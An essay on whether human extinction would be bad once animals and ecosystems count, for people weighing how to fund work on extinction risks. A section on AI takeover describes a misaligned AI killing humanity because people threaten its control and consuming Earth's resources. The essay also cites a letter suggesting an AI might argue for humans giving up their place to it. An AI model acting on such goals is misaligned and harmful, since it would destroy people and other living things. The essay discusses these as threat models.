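May and Benatar both distinguish people who are alive from people who might be born later. In 2018 May asked whether people now alive should end their lives to spare the animals. He had no final answer, but he thought demanding this would cause great suffering to people with much to lose, whereas people who never exist have no lives to sacrifice. The kind of extinction he takes seriously in his 2024 book is one in which people stop having children.

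Benatar is firmer. He thinks no life is worth starting but most lives are worth continuing, because people who already exist have an interest in staying alive. In his misanthropic argument, he concludes that each of us should not create new people. He does not conclude that anyone should kill members of a dangerous species, or even stop others from having children. So neither philosopher offers support to the people who commit mass murder over an environmental grievance in some of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios.

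Handfield's model helps explain why people facing extinction would still have good reason to resist it. He writes the well-being of generation i as wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n), where n is the total number of generations. Private goods, pᵢ, are those the generation produces and enjoys itself. Shared goods, sᵢ(n), depend on later generations carrying on its projects, such as a search for a cure or a struggle for fairer laws. If private goods are worth 10 and shared goods are worth 5, a generation with successors has well-being of 15, while the last generation has only 10.

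Humanity will die out eventually, so some generation must suffer this loss, and postponing extinction only passes it on to different people. Handfield concludes that extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, but that the last few generations would have very strong reasons of their own to prevent it. His model counts only human well-being. Counting animals' well-being too could strengthen the impartial case for human extinction, but people would still have their own reasons to prevent it.

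### What would change for a donor

The argument against human survival would matter most to longtermists, because it challenges the value of future people. An interview in the AMA Journal of Ethics (2025) contrasts two views of how bad extinction is. On the equivalence view, this depends only on what happens to the people alive at the time. The further loss view adds that it is bad if future generations never exist. If May's 2018 argument succeeded, the loss of those generations would no longer be a reason to prevent extinction, and might even be a reason for it.

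A longtermist would value preventing extinction far less if only the present century counted. In Thorstad's model, with a background risk of 0.1% per century, removing a one-off 10% risk of extinction is worth 100v, where v is the value of one century of human life. Counting only the present century reduces this to 0.1v, a thousand times less.

But most donors also care about people who are alive now, and an AI takeover in 2029 would kill them. Even a small chance of that would be well worth reducing for their sake. Someone who completely accepted Benatar's argument could decide never to have children and still spend a career trying to prevent a takeover.

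Counting the harm people do against human survival would not move climate change ahead of AI as a priority, because it would weaken the concern that warming might end humanity as much as the concern that AI might. Both would then be judged by the suffering they cause, and by that measure the money might be better spent on campaigns against factory farming or research into other kinds of meat.

Many of the ways humans could die out would not help animals. According to Kidd, May rules out nuclear war because it would harm too many other creatures. A misaligned AI that killed everyone might then cover forests and grassland with solar panels. The argument also makes some futures without extinction look worse, such as a permanent tyranny that kept factory farms running for ten thousand years. A donor who accepted the argument would have more reason to prevent that tyranny, and to make sure that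 any AI that outlasted us treated animals well.

Few people could be certain enough of the argument for accepting extinction to act on it without hesitation. The forum post *When has the world ever been net positive* treats uncertainty about which moral theory is true as the first obstacle. If humanity survives, people who later become convinced that it should die out can still stop having children, whereas nobody could correct a mistaken extinction. People would keep harming animals in the meantime, though, which is a reason to spend some of the money on helping animals now.

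## Which futures are worst if other living things count

How bad human extinction would be for the rest of the living world depends on how much of that world survives it. Philosophers often use a story Richard Routley published in 1973 to ask whether the fate of forests and animals should matter to us apart from any use we have for them.

### The last man

In one thought experiment, civilisation has collapsed and only one man is still alive. Before he dies, he sets about killing every animal and plant he can. No one else is alive for him to harm, and no later generation will miss the forests. Most people who hear the story still think he is doing something wrong, even if the killing is painless.

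Routley used the story to argue against a principle he thought lay at the core of Western ethics, that people may do whatever they like as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Lamb's *The Last Man* (2018) lays out the argument in two steps. If the principle is true, the last man is permitted to kill everything. He isn't permitted to, so the principle is false.

The man seems to be killing for the sake of it, so one could object that his motive is the real problem. Routley therefore told a second story, in which radiation has made everyone infertile and a large last generation knows it is the last. These people humanely kill all the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, and turn the forests into quarries and plantations, for ordinary reasons such as meeting their needs or keeping everyone in work. Routley thought they too had behaved badly.

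Many philosophers use these stories to argue that nature has intrinsic value, meaning value as an end in itself and not only as a means. Lamb points out that Routley's 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value and shows at most that a familiar principle is mistaken. But it is hard to explain the wrong in these stories without intrinsic value. As McShane notes in *Environmental Ethics*, if nature matters only because it serves human interests, it can't matter once there are no humans.

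The English philosopher G. E. Moore had used a similar test in 1903. He imagined two worlds that no human being would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist. He later decided instead that nothing is good unless it involves some conscious experience. That view still allows a forest full of monkeys to be good, but not a forest without animals.

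### Replies to the last-man story

Don Mannison, an early critic, complained that the story only appeals to a feeling. Someone who doesn't share the feeling has no reason to change their mind. A survey could measure how many people share it, but not whether they are right.

*Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings explains the sense of moral duty* (Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco, 2022) reports a survey in which 1,508 people in Singapore read about the last survivor of a world war, who sets a device to destroy all life 1,000 months later. On a scale from one to seven, their average agreement that this was wrong was about 5.4. The score was almost the same whether or not the story said that people had depended on nature before the war. The best predictor of a person's answer was how much they valued beings that can feel, ahead of how much they valued plants or ecosystems.

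That result confirms that the feeling is common, at least in one country. But the story doesn't show whether trees matter in themselves, because the last man also kills whales and monkeys, which gives anyone who cares about animals a reason to condemn him. To find that out, we would need a story about a last man on a planet with no animals.

Another early critic, Robert Elliot, thought that traditional ethics could condemn the last man, because on some theories it is good for people's wishes to come true even after they die. If somebody in 1978 wanted a mountain ash forest to be standing in 2078, cutting it down would frustrate that wish. Routley had already objected that the survival of the blue whale shouldn't depend on what people happen to see on television. On this theory, the last man's own wish for everything to die also counts.

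Some philosophers look for the fault in the person rather than in the loss. Altshuler examines accounts of this kind, including one based on the virtues a good person would have. The Conversation's *The moral value of wilderness* argues that people who cherish wild places as their heritage should want them to thrive long after humans are gone. These replies may well explain what is wrong with the last man, but they are less useful for comparing futures, because an asteroid could kill everything without anyone being at fault, and we would still want to know whether the result was bad.

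The most ambitious reply is that value depends on somebody doing the valuing, so a world without people, or anyone like them, contains nothing of value. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, compare this to the old argument that everyone is selfish because everyone acts on their own preferences. But my own preferences may be for someone else's good. Similarly, even if people decide what to value, they can value a wilderness that they will never visit and that does nothing for them. This seems right. It shows that people can coherently care about a world without humans, though not that they must.

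Weber (2017), in *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man*, sees a dilemma in the last man story. If the man is too much part of our world, our verdict may reflect only human concerns. If we imagine him too far outside it, we may no longer know what we mean by calling anything valuable. The story is therefore decent evidence of what people care about, but weak evidence that anything would have value if nobody had ever cared.

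### Whether a species can matter in itself

The American philosopher Holmes Rolston offers a better test of whether species matter. In his example, a collector wipes out a rare butterfly to raise the price of the specimens he already owns. Few people would object mainly because of the last butterflies' pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002), Rolston argues that a species usually matters more than any one of its members, because its loss closes off genetic possibilities and destroying it deliberately shows disrespect for the processes that produce living things.

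The philosopher Joel Feinberg doubted that we could have duties to something without interests. A butterfly might be able to suffer, but its species has no point of view from which things go well or badly. Paul Taylor answered that even a plant has a good of its own, because it can grow or wither. But by that standard HIV has a good of its own too, and hardly anyone thinks we should help it flourish.

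An essay published by IAI, a British philosophy organisation, also argues that there is no clear reason to think a variety of species is good in itself, and that the main harm of extinction is what happens to individual animals as their species declines. On this view, the extinction of a frog species is bad because thousands of frogs starve or lose their ponds as it dies out, and the death of the last frog is no worse than the death of any other.

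This disagreement is unsettled. McShane (2007), in *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn’t Give Up on Intrinsic Value*, offers a modest way to understand the pro-species side. Calling something intrinsically valuable is a claim about how we have reason to care about it, and doesn't require the butterfly to have some mysterious property. People can then ask whether they care about the butterfly species only for its uses, and many will find that they don't.

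### Five futures compared

Suppose that one of five things happens:

- Shared planet. People and wild nature both survive.
- Ruined planet. People survive, but most wild nature is gone.
- Wild planet. People die out and nature survives.
- Dead planet. All life ends, down to the microbes.
- Machine planet. All life ends, but a civilisation of AIs continues.

The table ranks these futures on three views. The anthropocentric view gives moral weight only to humans, the sentientist view gives it to every being that can feel, and the ecocentric view gives it to species and ecosystems as well. The ranks assume that people's lives are worth living. They also assume, generously, that people treat farmed animals decently and that most wild animals have good lives.

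| Future | Anthropocentric | Sentientist | Ecocentric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared planet | 1st | 1st | 1st or 2nd |
| Ruined planet | 2nd | 2nd or 3rd | 3rd |
| Wild planet | Joint 3rd | 2nd or 3rd | 1st or 2nd |
| Dead planet | Joint 3rd | 4th | Joint 4th |
| Machine planet | Joint 3rd | Level with the dead planet if the AIs can't feel; if they can, anywhere from best to worst | Joint 4th |

On the anthropocentric view, the last three futures are equally bad because none contains people. A milder version gives other living things a little weight, which would put the wild planet just ahead of the dead one. Someone who wants human art and science to outlast us might prefer the machine planet to the dead one.

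On the sentientist view, the shared planet ranks first because it has both happy people and happy animals. The ruined planet and the wild one are harder to compare. There are about eight billion people and probably more than a trillion wild fish, so a person's life would have to be worth more than a hundred times a fish's for the people to outweigh the fish. Many of us would accept that ratio because a person's life is longer and richer, but this relies on a guess about what life is like for a fish. If the people on the ruined planet kept today's factory farms, that future could be worse than the dead planet.

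The machine planet has no fixed place because nobody knows whether an AI could feel anything. If AIs can't, their civilisation is worth no more than bare rock on this view, however clever it is. If they can, they might far outnumber animals. Suppose, to invent some figures, that there is a 10% chance they can feel, and that if they can, there will be 1,000 times as much feeling as on Earth today. The expected amount is then 100 times today's, and whether it is mostly pleasure or mostly misery matters more than everything else in the table. Many people would distrust a conclusion that depends so heavily on a guess.

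*Epistle to the Successor*, a letter to a future AI, allows that the AI might find strong arguments for humans giving up their place to it, based on counting minds equally whatever they are made of. But, as with the arguments against human survival, ranking a future highly does not permit anyone to kill people to bring it about.

### Why an ecocentrist might want people to survive

The hardest comparison for an ecocentrist is between the shared planet and the wild planet. The wild planet looks better at first because it has no people to clear the forests. According to *Ecocentrism vs. Anthropocentrism*, the philosophers Arne Naess and J. Baird Callicott favoured a drastic reduction in the human population, and a few ecocentrists would welcome the permanent collapse of industrial civilisation.

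Jebari and Sandberg (2022), in *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension*, argue that this is a mistake even for someone who gives humans no weight. The Sun is slowly getting hotter, and in about a billion years it will evaporate the oceans and end life on Earth. A technological civilisation could in theory put shades in space or adjust the planet's carbon cycle. They estimate that this could give the living world roughly another billion years, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Humanity*.

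Mammal species usually last between one and ten million years, so people will probably be gone long before the oceans boil. Jebari replies that machines could do the work automatically, so people need to survive only long enough to start them. The harm people do along the way also counts for less over such long periods. If people halved the richness of the living world for ten million years, nature would lose the equivalent of five million good years. A 1 in 200 chance of adding a billion years would make up for that.

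People might also destroy the living world before they can save it. Jebari considers this risk small, because life is everywhere and no known technology could kill all of it. That argument is good for nuclear war and climate change but weaker for AI, where the worry is about technology that nobody has invented yet. The ranking depends on whether people, and whatever they build, are more likely to rescue the living world than to end it.

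Few ecocentrists give individual people no weight. In 1980 Callicott treated the good of the whole community of living things as the supreme principle, so that people should cull deer that threaten it. Critics pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to humans, and Tom Regan called it "environmental fascism". Callicott later gave individuals value of their own and ranked duties to human communities above those to nature. An ecocentrist who holds this later view would easily choose the shared planet, because it is the only future with both people and forests.

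### Whether nature would survive an AI takeover

Many people find some comfort in the thought that trees will grow through the cities after we are gone. For most ways humanity could end, that is probably right. A forum user called plex argues that misaligned AI is an exception in plex (2024), in *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?*

The argument is that an AI would still be there after killing everyone, whereas fallout and heat eventually fade. Almost any goal requires matter and energy, and living things use the same atoms and sunlight. An AI much more capable than any plant or animal would outcompete them for these resources, just as people have taken over much of the Earth's land from less capable species.

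The AI might not stop at the surface. There are about 12 million tonnes of rock and metal under every square metre of the Earth, and most of it would go unused if the planet were left intact. The AI could build factories that copy themselves, take the planet apart, and use the material to build structures in space that collect most of the Sun's light. This would destroy the forests along with the rest of the Earth. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that such an AI would most likely consume the Earth for its resources.

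Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to plex that this outcome is plausible but far from certain. Many people care about conservation, and it may be a fairly simple goal to give an AI. An AI that had gone only partly wrong might therefore still try to protect nature, and it could spare one planet by giving up a very small share of the resources within its reach.

A superintelligence would give up very little by sparing the Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* puts the Earth's share of the Sun's light at about one part in 2.2 billion. But he doesn't think so small a sacrifice is enough reason for a superintelligence to make it. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

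Yudkowsky is right that a favour needs a motive even when it takes few resources. But rich people do give money to causes they care about, and his conclusion is about superintelligences that don't care about us at all. Cotton-Barratt was describing one that cares a little about nature. So they disagree about what a misaligned AI would want, and working out how little sunlight it would give up by sparing Earth can't settle that disagreement.

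An AI that already controlled the solar system could easily do without one planet, but it would start out with all its factories and power stations on Earth. For its first years or decades, it would depend almost entirely on Earth's resources. Pollution and land use from its growing machine economy could do most of the damage in that period, unless the AI cared enough about nature to grow more slowly.

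*Epistle to the Successor* suggests a selfish reason for an AI to show restraint. It will know more later, so it might keep living things in case it finds a use for them, and bringing them back after destroying them could take more resources than leaving them alone. But a freezer full of seeds and DNA might be enough for that purpose.

Cotton-Barratt and plex ended up closer than their first exchange suggests. plex puts the chance that nature would survive an AI takeover that killed every human below 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt puts it at about 1%, partly to allow for errors in his own reasoning. An AI that cared enough to keep the forests would probably keep some people too. The main exception is an AI that killed everyone because people, unlike forests, threatened its control. Cotton-Barratt puts the chance at tens of per cent if the takeover killed most people but left a few alive.

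These figures are two people's opinions, and nobody has data to check them against. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought a takeover was unlikely to kill everyone, because the AI might be slightly kind or have reasons to bargain. The few survivors could then protect some wild places. The argument also doesn't apply to a person who uses AI to make a disease that kills only humans, because that disaster would lead to the wild planet.

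### If most wild lives are bad

The sentientist ranking assumed that wild animals mostly have good lives. Most animals die before adulthood, though television tends to show healthy adults. Suppose a pair of frogs lays 2,000 eggs in a lifetime. If the frog population stays the same size, two of the offspring survive to replace their parents and 1,998 die young, many of them from hunger or predation.

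If a full adult life is worth 100 units of good and each early death is 1 unit of bad, the total for a frog family with 2 full adult lives and 1,998 early deaths is 2 × 100 − 1,998 = −1,798. If each early death is only 0.05 units of bad, the total is 200 − 99.9, or about +100. The total changes sign at about 0.1 units per death. The value of a frog's family therefore depends on how much a tadpole suffers in its last moments, and nobody has measured that.

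If life is bad overall for the animals of most wild species, then losing wild nature is no loss on a sentientist view. The dead planet would rank above the wild planet, and a ruined planet without factory farms could rank above the shared one. The last man, who killed the animals painlessly, would have benefited them.

Some philosophers take conclusions like these as a reason to reject sentientism. According to Lan and colleagues, Mark Sagoff argued that an ethics based on animal suffering would oblige people to interfere with nature to reduce pain, which conflicts with ecologists' aim of conserving whole ecosystems. The conflict is real, but it doesn't show that the suffering is unimportant. A sentientist could reply that we admire ecosystems partly because we don't experience the predation ourselves.

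A better reply is that the evidence is too uncertain to show that wild animals' lives are bad overall. We don't know whether tadpoles or insects feel anything, and many eggs die before they have a brain. We also don't know how animals feel during the long stretches when nothing is attacking them. None of this shows that wild lives are good, but it makes destroying nature a reckless way to help animals, because nobody could reverse it if we turned out to be wrong about their lives.

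If people and animals both survive, people can learn more about wild suffering and perhaps reduce it. European governments already drop baits that vaccinate wild foxes against rabies, mainly to protect people and pets. Similar programs might one day reduce other diseases among wild animals. Someone worried about wild suffering therefore has a good reason to prefer the shared planet to the wild planet, where the suffering would continue and nobody could help. Even on the shared planet, animals would suffer while people looked for ways to help.

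An ecocentrist can say that species and ecosystems are worth keeping even if their members suffer. Rolston thinks natural processes, including predation, deserve respect. This reply faces the difficulty Todd May raised about art. If the works of Shakespeare can't justify the death of one innocent person, it isn't obvious that a variety of frogs can justify trillions of painful deaths. An ecocentrist who also gives some weight to suffering has to say how much of it would outweigh the value of a species or ecosystem.

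### When omnicide changes the order of priorities

To say that omnicide, in the sense of killing all life, is worse than human extinction is to rank the dead planet below the wild planet. Someone who counts only humans should reject this claim. A sentientist should accept it only if wild animals' lives are good on balance, while an ecocentrist should accept it regardless.

Counting other living things need not change what a donor funds. Toby Ord estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for an engineered pathogen. For simplicity, this example assumes that the AI catastrophe kills all life and the pathogen kills only humans. If only people count, AI is three times as large a risk as the pathogen. Counting the rest of life as much as humanity doubles the loss from AI, making it six times as large a risk. AI is the larger risk either way, so counting other life only strengthens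 the case for funding work on it.

The order can change when the probabilities are closer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is 6% for the pathogen and 4% for AI. Someone who counts only people puts the pathogen first. Someone who values the rest of life as much as humanity puts AI first, because the expected loss is 6 units from the pathogen and 4 × 2 = 8 from AI. The order switches once the rest of life is worth more than half as much as humanity.

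Comparing AI with the loss of wild habitats is harder, because that loss is partial but nearly certain. An ecocentrist might value the rest of life ten times as much as humanity, and expect farming and warming to destroy 10% of nature's value. If humanity is worth 1 unit, the habitat loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. A 10% chance of an AI destroying both humanity and the rest of life is an expected loss of 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 units. The two are almost equal, but if farming and warming destroyed 30% of nature's value, the habitat loss would be much larger, at 3 units.

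The result changes again if we consider how long each loss lasts. After past mass extinctions, the number of species recovered within roughly ten million years, which is 1% of the time life on Earth has left. If the ecocentrist cares about how rich the living world is over all the time it has left, the 10% loss shrinks from 1 unit to 0.01, about a hundredth of the loss from AI. A dead planet would almost certainly not recover, since life took around three billion years to get from microbes to animals.

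Rolston would not accept that calculation, because the new species that evolve in ten million years would not be the old ones. For someone who values a particular butterfly species, its extinction is as permanent as anything an AI could do. They could reasonably put habitats first if an extra dollar spent on them would achieve enough. Someone who values the richness of life in general has a strong reason to worry about AI, even if they don't care whether any humans survive.

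## What the record predicts about a long human future

The ranking of futures by what survives was based on the assumption that people would treat farmed animals decently, but nobody knows whether they will. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of later generations relies on a forecast of what those generations will do, perhaps for millions of years and on other planets. Much of the evidence for that forecast comes from what people have done so far.

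The expected value of reducing extinction risk is the fall in the probability of extinction multiplied by the difference in value between a future with people and a future without them. If a donation lowers the risk by one in a million, and the future with people is worth 1,000 units more than the future without them, the donation is worth 0.001 units. If the future with people is worse, the same donation does harm.

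### The case that survival is worth having

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that a future with people is probably better than one without them. They add up the welfare of all beings that can feel, however far in the future, counting an extra happy life as good and an extra miserable one as bad. Space has room for so many more beings than Earth that nearly all the expected good or bad lies in futures where people, or whatever they become, settle other planets.

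Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining that humanity spreads into space much as it is now, bringing farms and wild animals along. Most people say they are content with their lives, but factory-farmed animals probably have bad ones, and insects and spiders outnumber people by at least 100 million to one. In their model, this future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and an ant's about 250,000, so one person counts for as much as 344,000 ants by the first measure but only about 590 by the second. Since nobody knows how much an insect should count, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that projecting today's world forward doesn't settle whether the future would be good.

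Their main argument is about what future agents will want, meaning whoever is in control, whether people, their descendants or machines:

- Future agents will have much more powerful tools than ours, so their wishes will largely determine what the world is like.
- Some of those wishes will concern the welfare of others, as many of ours do.
- Future agents may want what we would want after careful thought, or things we don't care about either way. They are very unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we want, because there are countless things to want and few of them are the reverse of what we value.
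- They will therefore put far more effort into creating what we would call good than into creating what we would call bad.

A few very good futures could outweigh many poor ones, so the argument doesn't require most futures to be good. Agents in a poor future mostly pursue things that are neutral to us and do harm only incidentally, while those in a good future deliberately spend resources on making lives go well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this deliberate effort to create much more value than incidental harm destroys.

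The obvious difficulty is harm that people cause as a by-product of pursuing something else. Engineers developed factory farming because people wanted cheap meat, and hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the animals' suffering outweighs what people gain, and that the suffering of enslaved people likewise outweighed what others gained from slavery.

They reply that a mind built to be happy could experience far more happiness per unit of energy than a working animal or machine experiences suffering. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a small part of our experience is intensely good or bad. If even a few future agents cared enough to build such minds, the resulting happiness might outweigh a great deal of suffering caused by neglect.

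This reply has little support from history, which has many examples of suffering on an industrial scale but none of anyone producing happiness on that scale. The reply therefore relies on a prediction that future agents will do something new. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are suitably cautious, concluding that settling space looks good on most views that add up welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority.

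### Leaving the decision to wiser descendants

If people survive, their descendants would have longer to study whether settling space would do more harm than good, and could decide against it if so. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this possibility is worth less than it seems. They illustrate why with a table of invented values for settling space, and assume that its four combinations are equally likely.

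| View we would hold after careful thought | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness matters too | −5 | +100 |

The average is −3.75. If good agents concluded that preventing suffering matters most, they would stay at home, which would change the −10 to 0 and raise the average by 2.5 units, to −1.25. The worst outcome would still be −100, because indifferent agents would not stay at home.

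### Doubts from other longtermists

Critics who share the longtermist outlook think the case for survival is much less secure. Many of them give suffering more weight than happiness. On a strong version of this view, no amount of happiness makes up for a large number of beings in agony, and a future big enough to contain immense happiness would very probably also contain such agony.

They also expect the values that spread furthest to be those that favour spreading, whether or not the resulting lives are good. Someone in 1921 who saw that people were becoming kinder might have predicted that humans would cause less suffering over the next century, without foreseeing the rise of factory farming.

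A related objection is that a good life needs many things, such as health, freedom and friends, whereas severe pain alone is enough to make a life bad. Beings that someone creates as tools, without caring how they feel, would then have bad lives more often than good ones. This plausibly explains what happened to chickens. The objection weakens the assumption that indifferent agents leave the world roughly neutral, though it doesn't show that agents who care would fail to improve it.

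Other critics share Svoboda's doubt that anyone can measure good against bad. If they are right, nobody can prove whether good outweighed bad in any century, which undermines confident pessimism as much as confident optimism.

### How small changes reverse the answer

Suppose there is a 70% chance of a future worth +10 and a 30% chance of one worth −20. The expected value of survival is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. Moving five percentage points from the good future to the bad one changes the expected value to 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 20 = −0.5, which makes survival bad on average.

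If the good future has value G and the bad one has value −L, survival is worth having only if the chance of the good one is greater than L/(G + L).

| Good future | Bad future | Chance of the good future needed |
|---|---|---|
| +100 | −20 | 17% |
| +10 | −10 | 50% |
| +10 | −20 | 67% |
| +10 | −100 | 91% |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe something like the +100 row is realistic, because the best futures would be so good. Someone who gives great weight to suffering will prefer the −100 row. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, thinks suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. If the good and bad futures were otherwise the same size, the good one would then need a probability of 80% to 91% for the two to balance. He expects bad things to be less common than missed chances to create good ones, so he is more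 hopeful than this weighting suggests.

### How much environmental history should change the odds

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. A 70% chance of a good future means odds of 7 to 3. To update those odds, we divide them by how many times as likely the evidence is for a species heading for a bad future as for one heading for a good future. The break-even chance of 67% means odds of 2 to 1. Evidence only 1.17 times as likely for the species heading for a bad future would lower the odds that far, because (7/3) ÷ 1.17 is about 2.

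That is very weak evidence, so environmental history could easily change the answer for someone who starts at 70%. Someone who starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would need evidence that is 4.5 times as likely to come from the badly behaved species as from the other one.

Much of the record may not be even weak evidence that a long human future would go badly. Any species that discovered coal before it understood the climate would probably have warmed its planet, including one that later became careful and kind, so harm that people did in ignorance hardly changes the odds. The decades of carbon emissions and leaded petrol after clear warnings are stronger evidence, because a careful species would probably have stopped sooner. The recovery of the ozone layer is evidence for a better future.

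The person who said 70% presumably already knew about climate change and factory farming. If they lower the figure because someone calls the same events omnicide, they are counting the evidence twice. New evidence about how companies hid what they knew could reasonably change the figure.

The record is also very short. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that we have about 200 years of industrial history from which to predict perhaps 500 million years on Earth, and much longer elsewhere. Earlier forecasters might not have considered animals or known that there were other planets to settle. The record is better evidence about the next century than about the next million years, except where people in the next century make irreversible decisions.

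### Whether by-product harm will grow or shrink

Total harm is the harm done per unit of activity multiplied by the amount of activity. If harm per unit falls by 2% a year while activity grows by 3%, total harm after a century is about two and a half times as large, even though each unit of activity does much less harm. If harm per unit falls by 3% and activity grows by 2%, total harm falls to about a third. Over a thousand years the gap between the two cases would be enormous, so extrapolating from trends can support almost any long-run forecast.

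Cleaner technology gives some reason to expect less harm. Solar power can replace coal, and meat grown from cells or made from plants may become cheaper than meat from animals. Better tools also make it easier to be kind. We can now help an injured stranger by calling an ambulance instead of carrying them home and nursing them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most suffering people cause today comes from indifference or laziness rather than cruelty, so it could disappear once the kinder choice is the easier one.

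Moral concern has widened too. Most societies have abolished slavery, and many people now object to the way farms treat animals. But the average person has been eating more meat for over 50 years. Concern for animals may not reduce their suffering much unless people act on it or someone makes alternatives to meat cheap.

Greater power, however, lets the same carelessness do more damage. It can also create new kinds of victims. One possible example is a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on a computer, though it is still unclear whether anyone will ever be able to mistreat one. If such minds can feel, billions of copies could depend entirely on how much their owners care about them.

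Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we will treat other minds that we see mainly as tools. Drawing this narrower lesson from the record seems fairer than using it to judge humanity in general. People have repeatedly neglected beings who were useful to them, different from them and unable to complain, and digital minds might be all three. Unlike chickens, though, digital minds might be able to argue their own case, unless their makers trained them not to.

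### Settling space

In his book *Dark Skies* (2020), the international relations scholar Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would make humanity less safe. He thinks a Mars colony, which many supporters of space travel see as insurance against a disaster on Earth, could itself cause such a disaster. *Not so dark skies*, a defense of space settlement in The Space Review, reports that he derives twelve propositions from geopolitics, the study of how states compete for territory, and uses them to predict how colonies would behave.

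He worries that settlements far from Earth would be hard to govern together. They might compete for resources, and people living in such different conditions would gradually change in body and outlook until they felt little in common with anyone on Earth. A technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Earth's strong gravity makes this worse, because attackers in space could strike Earth easily, while defenders would have to launch everything from the ground. A world government might become a tyranny in trying to meet such threats.

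Deudney therefore wants people to give up colonies and large structures in space for at least several centuries. He would keep scientific missions, asteroid defences, and satellites that monitor the environment and compliance with arms treaties.

The planetary scientist Ian Crawford, in his review *Dark Skies* (2022), accepts much of this. He thinks that if nobody governs space, a hostile group is much more likely than nature to hit Earth with a large asteroid in the next few centuries. But he proposes a federal government that colonies would join from the start. Although the solar system is vast, a message crosses it faster than a letter crossed the thirteen American states in 1787. He also worries that if people wait for centuries, they may miss their chance to gain a foothold in space.

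Crawford's comparison is helpful for voting and negotiation, which need only messages, but less reassuring about enforcement. A government can hear within minutes that a colony is building a weapon, but may need months to send anyone to stop it. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022) reports that Deudney sees the same difficulty with AI, because Earth could not easily prevent a distant colony from developing a dangerous system.

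Fenwick also finds two gaps in Deudney's case. Deudney hardly considers digital minds, although many people expect them to do most of the settling of space. He also doesn't explain how much force it would take to keep everyone on Earth, and a worldwide ban lasting centuries might require the kind of government he fears.

Space debris is the closest parallel to planetary harm on Earth. Each satellite operator gains from a launch, while everyone shares the risk from the debris, and one collision can produce fragments that cause many more collisions. Perkovich (2022), also reviewing *Dark Skies*, warns that such a cascade would only repeat the problems people already have on Earth. Debris shows that people can spoil a place before anyone lives there, although it would not harm plants or animals.

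The effect on animals could be much larger. If settlers made other planets habitable and stocked them with wildlife, they would also spread whatever suffering wild animals experience. Even a one-in-a-million chance that people do this on a million Earth-sized planets adds, in expectation, one more Earth's worth of wild animals. Whether that is good depends on whether wild lives are good, which is as uncertain here as it was for the frogs.

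Visser (2018), in *Keeping Our Eggs in Earth's Basket*, concludes that the law should forbid settling space. His main reason is the anti-natalist view that having children is wrong, so his conclusion will not persuade people who reject that view. He also fears that people would mistreat any life that already exists elsewhere, because they have treated other animals on Earth so badly. This concern doesn't depend on anti-natalism, but it supports rules for meeting alien life more directly than a ban on living on the Moon.

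Settlers might instead find suffering that they could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this as a reason for humanity to survive even if preventing suffering matters most. Their estimate assumes that future agents will spend 40 times as much effort helping as deliberately harming. Nobody has measured this ratio, and the answer depends on it. Critics think 10 to 1 is the most anyone could justify, and calculate that at that ratio the expected harm would exceed the expected relief.

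### When mistakes become permanent

People removed lead from petrol and saved the ozone layer because they could change their minds. If a world government had followed the US Bureau of Mines' advice on leaded petrol in 1925 and made its rules permanent, petrol might still contain lead. The record suggests that people often correct a harm only after decades, so a civilisation that made its values permanent early would keep the mistakes it had not yet noticed.

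Such mistakes are easy to miss. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that most people since the start of farming have lived in societies with grave wrongs, such as slavery or the subjection of women, and that these wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims. We have no good reason to think that people in the 2020s have found all the wrongs in their own societies.

Advanced AI could make values last much longer than they have in the past. Dictators die and their successors change course, but an AI system could keep enforcing a founder's rules indefinitely. Claims to space could have a similar effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if AI causes very fast industrial growth, people might start settling other star systems within years or decades. The first settlers could then claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever reach.

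The history of leaded petrol can't show us how people will behave in a million years, but it does let us predict that they will be wrong about something important in 2040. If decisions made that year become permanent, even an ordinary mistake could have enormous consequences.

### Improving the future or making it more likely

MacAskill compares two ways to help the long-term future. One is to raise the chance of surviving this century, by which he means avoiding an existential catastrophe such as an AI takeover. The other is to improve the future if people survive. He suggests that the chance of survival is above 80% and that the future would be worth less than 10% of the best that people could feasibly achieve.

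Suppose the chance of survival is exactly 80% and a surviving future would have exactly 10% of the best possible value. Removing all the danger would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival, which would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the best possible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of that future from 10% to 12.5% would gain as much as removing all the danger.

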